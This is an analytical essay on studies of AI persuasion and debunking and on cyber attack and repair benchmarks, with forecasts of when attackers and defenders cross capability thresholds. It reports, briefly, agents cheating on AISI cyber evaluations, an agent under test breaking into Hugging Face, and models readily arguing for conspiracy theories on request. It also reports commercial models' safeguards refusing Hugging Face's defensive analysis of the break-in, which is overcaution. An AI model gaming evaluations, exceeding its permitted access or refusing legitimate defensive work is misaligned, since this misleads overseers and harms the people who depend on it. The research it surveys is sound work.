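Most of the damage from a false belief comes when someone acts on it, for example by voting, refusing a vaccine or sending money to a stranger, so a correction is in time if it reaches the person before they act. There may be weeks to correct a voter's false belief but only a few minutes to correct a scam victim's.

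### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which tried to rebut their evidence. The rest talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

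Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is a drop of about 20% from where people started. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and detected no return to the old belief. If everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

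According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the other 0.8% as misleading.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and report the same 20% drop, which was just as durable. A report from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan is more reassuring. He told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

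The effect doesn't seem to depend on one topic or on the novelty of talking to a machine. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes a trial with 1,224 believers in antisemitic theories. Debunking also made participants who disliked Jews view them more favourably. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports a trial with 955 people in which debunking worked even when participants thought a human expert was writing to them.

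New conspiracy theories are a harder test because a model has no old rebuttals to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that a chatbot could reduce these beliefs too, in experiments that began soon after each event. The chatbot told users when nobody yet knew the answer. So d can be a matter of days even for a new rumour, if the person is willing to talk.

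### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could also promote conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had room to move in either direction.

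| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions is not statistically significant. Removing the safeguards also made little difference, because ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard the case against.

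Corrections more than reversed the harm. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, answered the exact claims the person had just heard, and reached everyone. If only 5% of the people a chatbot misleads had the second conversation, the average belief across the group would still rise by 13.6 − 0.05 × 19.2, or about 12.6 points, which is 93% of the original effect. The experiments also don't show how long a false belief would last without correction, because it would have been unethical to leave participants misinformed to find out.

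### Why volume persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested what makes a model persuasive by having 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Its main finding is that models persuade by packing a conversation with claims that sound like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal details about the listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point on average.

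Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 points lower.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore made more than three times as many accurate claims as the average (about 15.5 against 4.7), but more than seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 against 0.9).

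The false claims seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

The study also suggests that restricting the best models would do little to delay misuse. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would shift opinion most, and used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

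*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each, and they could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

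The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

In a separate experiment, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than those who had talked about something else, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more. The June 2026 version of the preprint described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the fundraisers, and the current version describes it as more than three times as effective.

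When the researchers asked people about their political views again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects of debunking seem to last longer, perhaps because evidence can settle a question of fact, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy. But the 2024 debunking study followed people for only two months, and nobody has directly compared debunking and political persuasion over the same period.

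### Whether truth gives an advantage

If persuasive ability doesn't favour either side, one side may still have an advantage because of the truth, people's willingness to listen, money to reach them, or the standard of accuracy each side has to meet. Of these, researchers have tested the effect of truth most thoroughly.

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, true and false claims were about equally persuasive on average. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought they had heard lies was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

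Two results were more encouraging. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The difference was larger for what people said they would share. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who said they would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After the model promoted the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This may be because people fear that spreading something false would hurt their reputations. But the posts were hypothetical, and people can act on a belief without sharing it.

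Debunking had a clear advantage only when the researchers required GPT-4o to stick to accurate claims. That instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracies by about two thirds but barely changed its power to debunk them. In about 15% of the promotion conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Fact-checkers would find such a conversation hard to deal with, because it may contain no false sentence to correct.

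A developer can build in a similar requirement. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy in only 21% of conversations, while the other three recent models followed it in 88 to 97%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Such refusals don't stop anyone who runs a small open-weight model trained to persuade.

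### Who joins the conversation

All these experiments used paid participants, and critics object that the results therefore overstate how persuasive chatbots are outside the laboratory. Few people would choose to spend 15 minutes discussing pensions policy with a stranger's chatbot. Both of Hackenburg's papers include the same caveat about their results.

The objection is very strong for attempts to shift a whole population. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1% of them have a conversation like those in the 2026 study. If their views shift by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is about 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, that average drops to about 0.02 points within a year. These are points on a scale of agreement, and the effect on votes could be smaller. Repeated conversations might add up, but that hasn't been tested.

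The results are harder to explain as politeness, because people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to give the same answer ten months later. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. They had already agreed to take part in a survey, so this is better evidence that people will continue such a conversation than that they would start one.

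The objection is also weaker for people who already ask chatbots about the news, because they don't have to be recruited. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An honest assistant that many people already use may correct more false beliefs than a debunking site, because someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory has no reason to visit the site.

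People who want to mislead can message people who never asked to hear from them, without saying who they are or what they want, and a fraudster needs only a few replies. Willingness to take part therefore probably favors attackers in fraud and defenders in everyday questions. This has hardly been tested, because experiments can't easily include people who refuse to join them.

### Who pays to reach people

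Once a conversation with a model costs pennies, most of the expense is in getting someone's attention. Suppose it costs £5 to get one person into a conversation. A fraudster who takes £2,000 from one person in 100 earns £20 per conversation on average, and can continue for as long as that return lasts. A charity that corrects medical rumours earns nothing from the people it helps, so a donor has to cover the whole £5. Even with equally persuasive models, the two can therefore reach very different numbers of people.

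Political campaigns fall somewhere in between. They already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to answer replies. Reach may matter more to them than quality, since messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Cheap AI could help a small charity that can't afford professional fundraisers, but a large organisation would still be able to contact more people.

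None of the persuasion experiments tested who would pay to reach people, because the researchers paid for every participant's attention. The strongest point in the defenders' favour is that AI companies and search engines already spend heavily to attract users for other reasons, so people trying to correct a rumour pay nothing extra for an accurate answer to reach those users. This also means a few companies decide what most people hear. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to the same models, the models' makers could tilt a debate by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

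### The cost of an honest mistake

A public health agency that makes a false claim may lose the trust it depends on, while someone posting falsehoods from an anonymous account can open another. The agency therefore needs a more accurate model than the anonymous poster does, a difference similar to the reliability gap in software security.

That standard is hard to meet in a long conversation. When ordinary GPT-4o argued against conspiracies, 4.5% of its important checkable claims were clearly false. If each conversation contains 13 such claims and the errors are independent, about 45% of conversations contain at least one clearly false claim. An agency might find that unacceptable even though the conversations leave people better informed on average.

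In the experiments, requiring accuracy barely weakened the debunking. Belief fell by 11.0 points with the requirement and 12.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But an agency that had to verify every claim before sending it would lose speed and volume, the source of AI's advantage over the debaters. Slowing the AI down reduced its effect by about 4 points. The experiments didn't test how much trust an honest organisation loses when somebody catches a mistake, which probably matters more to the agency than a few points of persuasion.

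### Tools for better public reasoning

Several tools use the same abilities to help people check claims, reach agreement or predict events. Most of them have not left the laboratory:

| Tool | What the AI does | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots and search summaries | Answer questions about whether a claim is true | Routine |
| AI-written Community Notes | Draft corrections for people to rate | Live on the social network X |
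| Forecasting assistants | Estimate probabilities and question a person's reasoning | Some specialist use, mostly experiments and tournaments |
| Debunking conversations | Answer one person's evidence for a false belief | Experiments |
| Pre-bunking articles | Warn people about a rumour before they meet it | Experiments |
| Habermas Machine | Draft a statement that a divided group can support | Experiments |

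Chatbots do fairly well against recent propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories to popular tools. The chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time. They let falsehoods pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than the results themselves.

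Chatbots are less dependable on science and health. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims and got about 80% right, where guessing would get 50%. Asked the same question ten times, it sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times. In another test, run in February 2025, experts found problems with half of the answers five chatbots gave to health questions that attract misinformation (HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics*, 2026). The answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and newer models may do better. But a person who asks once and gets a confident answer can't tell whether the chatbot would answer differently if asked again.

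Community Notes are short corrections that X attaches to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate them, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Since 2025 X has also let AI systems submit notes, but people still rate them. This resembles the software patching problem, because AI speeds up the writing but not the rating. Suppose a note takes five hours to write and ten to collect enough ratings, and the number of people who have yet to see the post halves every five hours. A human-written note arrives in time for an eighth of the audience, and one that AI writes instantly arrives in time for a quarter. Using AI doubles the number of people who see the note with the post, but three quarters of the audience still see the post without it.

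Pre-bunking avoids the delay by warning people before they see a rumour. WashU (2026) describes an experiment in which some of 4,293 American voters read a short AI-written warning about an election rumour before they read a persuasive article promoting it. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who hadn't read the warning and fell slightly among those who had, a difference of 0.55 points. The effect was smaller a week later, so the timing matters. Experts had to refine the AI's instructions first, but after that, extra human review of each article made no detectable difference. An election office could therefore prepare warnings about familiar voting-machine rumours long before polling day, although it can't warn people about a rumour nobody has predicted.

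The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to find common ground instead of changing minds. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The group then criticises the winning draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage over mediators is modest, but a government could hold many more such discussions if it didn't need a skilled mediator for each one. A lobbyist could misuse the same predictions to find the most acceptable wording for a decision already made.

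Forecasting has an advantage over these other tools because people can eventually check predictions against what happened. In a study of 991 people by Schoenegger and colleagues, help from a language model made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate. Accuracy improved even when the researchers had instructed the model to be overconfident, so part of the benefit may have come from thinking a question through with the model. AI systems now compete in public forecasting tournaments, where a model that sounds convincing but is often wrong loses points.

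## Measuring and forecasting when each side crosses its threshold

Forecasting tournaments can score predictions because anyone can check the answers to their questions. Nobody can check a forecast of when AI will become useful to attackers until someone defines "useful". One possible definition, based on the earlier reliability thresholds, is that AI becomes useful to an attacker once its success rate exceeds C/V, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a successful attack. A test of attack therefore needs to record successes and costs. A defender's threshold depends on how much harm bad patches do, so a test of defence also needs to record what the system breaks.

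Most tests cover only attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) into one index. Only one focuses on defence, and in it models must turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. The index can therefore help date attackers' progress but is little use for dating progress by defenders.

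### Attack and repair on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here because agents attack and repair the same flaws. It contains 40 flaws in real programs, each of which had earned its finder between $10 and $30,485. In separate tasks, agents look for flaws with no guidance, exploit a flaw from a description, and patch a flaw from a description.

One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another user's project. An agent fixed it by adding a condition to one line of code, requiring the project to belong to the user's organisation. The patch passed because it blocked the researchers' exploit without breaking the program. The researchers used one exploit for each flaw, and acknowledge that they could be more confident in a patch that stopped several.

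| Agent | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five simpler agents that the researchers built | 37.5% to 67.5% | 35% to 60% |

The commercial agents were all better at patching flaws than at exploiting them, but this may be due more to the software around the model than to the model. In one of the researchers' simpler agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws, and none of those agents patched more than 60%. In Claude Code, nearly the same model exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%, so a change of tools was enough to reverse which side was ahead. Finding flaws was much harder than exploiting or patching them, and the best agent succeeded at only 12.5% of those tasks.

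On EVMbench, by contrast, AI agents were better at exploiting flaws than at finding or fixing them. The benchmark uses 120 flaws from 40 past audits of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at finding them, found 45.6%.

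The reversal is more likely due to what the agents knew. Grading doesn't explain it, because *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes a patch test much like BountyBench's. On BountyBench, the agent gets a description of the flaw it has to patch. On EVMbench, according to the same paper, patching is hard mostly because the agent has to find the flaw first. The 72% also comes from a selected subset of the flaws. So AI could be good at repairing flaws it knows about and still poor at finding and repairing them, and neither benchmark proves that one side has a general advantage.

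Attack scores on EVMbench rose quickly. Paradigm, the investment firm that helped build it, reported that the share of critical flaws exploited rose from under 20% to over 70%. The BountyBench scores in the table come from early 2025 models, so they can't show whether repair kept pace. Somebody would have to run the same paired test on each new model to find out when each side crosses its threshold.

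Peng and colleagues also checked whether EVMbench scores carry over to new attacks. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after every tested model was released, so none could have been in the training data. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts by five agents produced a profitable attack. If the attempts were independent, this result would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 2.7%. But all five agents faced the same 22 cases, and treating the 110 attempts as only 22 raises that limit to about 13%.

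The retest ended in March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview's release. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview later exploited every flaw in one of Anthropic's smart-contract tests, but the test used thefts from 2020 to 2025, so the model may have learned about some of them in training. Peng and colleagues also have ties to BlockSec, a company that audits smart contracts and might lose business to automated audits. Another auditor, OpenZeppelin (2026), found that EVMbench labels as high severity at least four flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. That would be about 3% of the 120, too few to explain the gap between 72% and zero.

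A more serious problem for measuring defence is that neither EVMbench nor the retest penalises false alarms. An agent that reports 50 real flaws in a list of 60 gets the same score for finding flaws as one that reports the same 50 in a list of 5,000, even though a maintainer could use the first list but probably not the second.

### Tests with only an attacker

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests only exploitation, using 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. For the main results, the researchers switched off the models' safeguards and the programs' standard defences.

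Multiplying the average cost of an attempt by 898, then dividing by the number of successes, gives the cost of one working exploit, including the money spent on failures:

| Model | Flaws exploited | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | about $675 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | about $420 |
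| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | about $260 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | not published | not published |

For a $10,000 prize, GPT-5.5 would break even at a success rate of about 0.35%, and it succeeded 13.4% of the time. Even Opus 4.6, at 1.7%, was well above its break-even rate of about 0.2%. By this measure, attackers crossed their threshold some time ago. But the agents didn't have to find the flaws, and the standard defences were off. Turning them back on substantially reduced the success rates, though not to zero.

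The scores also depend on how long a model keeps working. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. That makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from skill.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents with the defences on. The agents get the patch for each of 41 V8 flaws and have to work back to an exploit, as an attacker might after an update. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview completed the last step for 18 flaws. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 completed it, for one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. The US government comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 also used this benchmark.

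Counting the steps a model completes should give earlier warning than a pass-or-fail score. A model that can read and change memory it shouldn't reach is closer to a full exploit than one that can only crash the program, but both would fail a pass-or-fail test. In this case the warning would have been short, because most public models were still far from the last step when Mythos Preview was already reaching it.

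The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer attacks on simulated company networks, where the agent starts with access to one machine. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial system in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed that attack.

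These networks have no active defenders, and AISI acknowledges that models aren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, so it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%, and the success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. AISI plans to add active defenders to its tests, which would help show when attackers cross the threshold for actively defended targets.

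A model can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. ExploitGym uses another AI system to check that an exploit relies on the intended flaw, while ExploitBench uses fixed checks with secret values that change each time. According to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, OpenAI was running ExploitGym when its agent broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was stronger evidence of the agent's ability to attack than another point on the benchmark would have been.

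### A doubling time that kept changing

AISI also estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

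The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times longer, or about 4.9 doublings away. Getting there would take 39 months, until early 2029, if each doubling takes eight months, but only 23 months, until about September 2027, if each takes 4.7 months. But by mid-May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more.

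This calculation is rough because it starts from one model instead of AISI's fitted trend. There are also only six long tasks, and AISI timed human experts on only some of them. Still, these problems can't easily explain forecasts that are 16 and 32 months late.

AISI checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave estimates from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range doesn't allow for the next model being unlike those already in the data, and it didn't include the estimate AISI had made three months earlier.

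Other measurements differ too. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested tasks with ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

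How much computing evaluators allow also affects the result. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. A tight limit may therefore understate AI's ability to attack more than its ability to do defensive work that is hard to check.

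### When the predicted order reverses

An error in the estimated doubling time moves both crossing dates and can change their order. Suppose attackers are three doublings from their threshold and defenders are four from theirs, and forecasters think each side's ability doubles every five months. The forecast would then have attackers crossing after 15 months and defenders after 20.

Now suppose attack really improves a little more slowly, doubling every 5 + u months, and defence a little faster, doubling every 5 − u months. Defenders cross first if

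4 × (5 − u) < 3 × (5 + u), or u > 5/7

An error of about three weeks (five sevenths of a month) is enough to reverse the order. If both thresholds were three doublings further away, an error of 12 days would be enough, even though the predicted gap would still be five months.

The errors may not point in opposite directions, so the chance of a reversal is more informative than the worst case. If the errors in the two doubling times are independent and follow bell curves, the typical error in the gap is √(3² + 4²), or five, times the error in each doubling time:

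| Typical error in each doubling time | Typical error in the five-month gap | Chance that defenders cross first |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 2.5 months | 2% |
| One month | 5 months | 16% |
| Two months | 10 months | 31% |

AISI's estimate changed by 3.3 months between November and February, so a typical error of one or two months isn't pessimistic. With a typical error of two months, a forecast that attackers will cross first has almost a one in three chance of being wrong, even if both thresholds are set correctly.

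If the same improvements speed up attack and defence equally, the predicted order is much more certain. Attackers then cross their threshold after three doublings and defenders after four, and the pace affects only the length of the gap. The earlier conversion of a reliability gap into 9 to 10 months depends on this assumption, because it used one doubling time for both sides. Repeated paired benchmarks could test the assumption, but a doubling time for attack alone can't.

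### Company thresholds and a counterpart for defence

AI companies use thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in cyber if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a cost-based level for models that cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. This measure is closer to the C/V calculation, but it is much harder to observe than whether an exploit works.

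As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in the model's February 2026 system card. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The seven months between the two labels aren't a precise measure of progress. A precautionary label, like Anthropic's judgments about biological weapons, reflects what a company can't rule out, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been well short of the High threshold.

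None of these definitions mentions how well a model repairs flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the model that exploited 72% of EVMbench's flaws and fixed 41.5%, so a company could reasonably restrict it as an attack tool before a hospital could rely on it to write patches. A threshold for defence should describe protection in use, because a model's skill is only one part of the protection delay. Some possible measures are:

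| Area | Measure | Figures so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Share of serious flaws that owners have fixed on their machines within 30 days | 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to use fully fixed; a median of 43 days to fix them |
| Biology | Days from a pathogen's genome to a tested countermeasure | 326 for the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine backed by a large trial; CEPI's goal is 100 |
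| Synthetic media | Share of fakes caught from generators newer than the detector, at a fixed rate of false alarms | AUC of 69.7% for the best of nine detectors on the DF26 clips, and 95.8% for the later TwinD |

The software measure has to count installation as well as patches. If makers fix 70% of serious flaws in time and owners install each fix on 60% of affected machines by day 30, the score is 42%. The score also depends on when the 30 days start. For Copy Fail, if they had started with the private report, they would have ended a week before the public heard of the flaw, with almost every machine unprotected. Starting at public disclosure could have produced a good score, even though reports of attacks appeared after one day.

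Aspen Digital cites a dashboard that now puts the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use at under a day, so 30 days is far too long for the flaws attackers want most. A second figure could cover these flaws by measuring the share of affected machines that had a patch or a temporary shield before the first known attack. It would directly measure whether d ≤ h + a, but only afterwards, and it would overstate protection whenever early attacks went unnoticed.

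Defenders also need a model that will carry out their requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests to analyse the attack, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A model that passes a test of defensive skill with its safeguards off hasn't crossed a useful threshold for a company that can get only the restricted version.

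Developers should learn how long a countermeasure takes before a pandemic starts. They could rehearse with a virus that is new to them but known to the organisers, and time everything up to the first volunteer's dose. Reaching that dose took 65 days in 2020, and the 100-day plan allows about five weeks. A rehearsal couldn't measure the time needed to count infections in a large trial, but it could test the stages where AI, prototype vaccines and better management are supposed to help.

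When testing detectors, it is important that developers finish the detector before the test's generators come out. The threshold might be catching 90% of the fakes from those generators while flagging one real clip in 1,000. By the earlier estimate, TwinD would catch only about 55%, even if it could flag one real clip in 100. The test would also need new generators every few months, because developers would soon train their detectors on the old ones.

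### Grading predictions from 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said organisations had a "three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven exploits start to become normal, R&D World reported. That window would end between mid-August and mid-October.

Klarich was roughly right about when attacks using AI agents would spread. Aspen Digital reports that in July the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. The agent rewrote its own exploit in 31 seconds during the attack. Attackers were using the ARTEX kit by August, and Anthropic's September report described how every class of attacker it investigated was using agents.

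Whether it "became normal" is less clear. If normal means most exploits, AI would have to have made the exploits for about ten of the 18 flaws that Google saw attackers exploit each month. Public evidence falls far short of that, though attackers rarely leave proof of how they wrote their code. Mosk's data also shows no detectable rise in the number of exploited flaws at Glasswing's partners. Klarich deserves credit for giving dates, but his wording is vague enough that his forecast could be judged right or wrong, and his company sells protection against the attacks he predicted.

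On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, told company boards to act in "months, not years". The Hugging Face break-in came less than a month later, as did Kimi K3, which shortened attackers' wait for strong hacking tools, so the agencies' urgency looks justified. But as a forecast, "months, not years" would have been hard to prove wrong before 2028. It was also mainly advice, so the better test is whether companies patched faster. The available figures are too old to show that.

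The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) used a more precise threshold. It asked biology and biosecurity experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the virologists. This happened before the study came out and at least five years earlier than most of the experts had predicted.

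The test measures knowledge, and the trial with 153 novices suggests that knowledge doesn't turn easily into laboratory success. The experts also estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model reached the threshold. These forecasts are almost impossible to grade, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either risk, with a 97% chance at the lower one and 86% at the higher.
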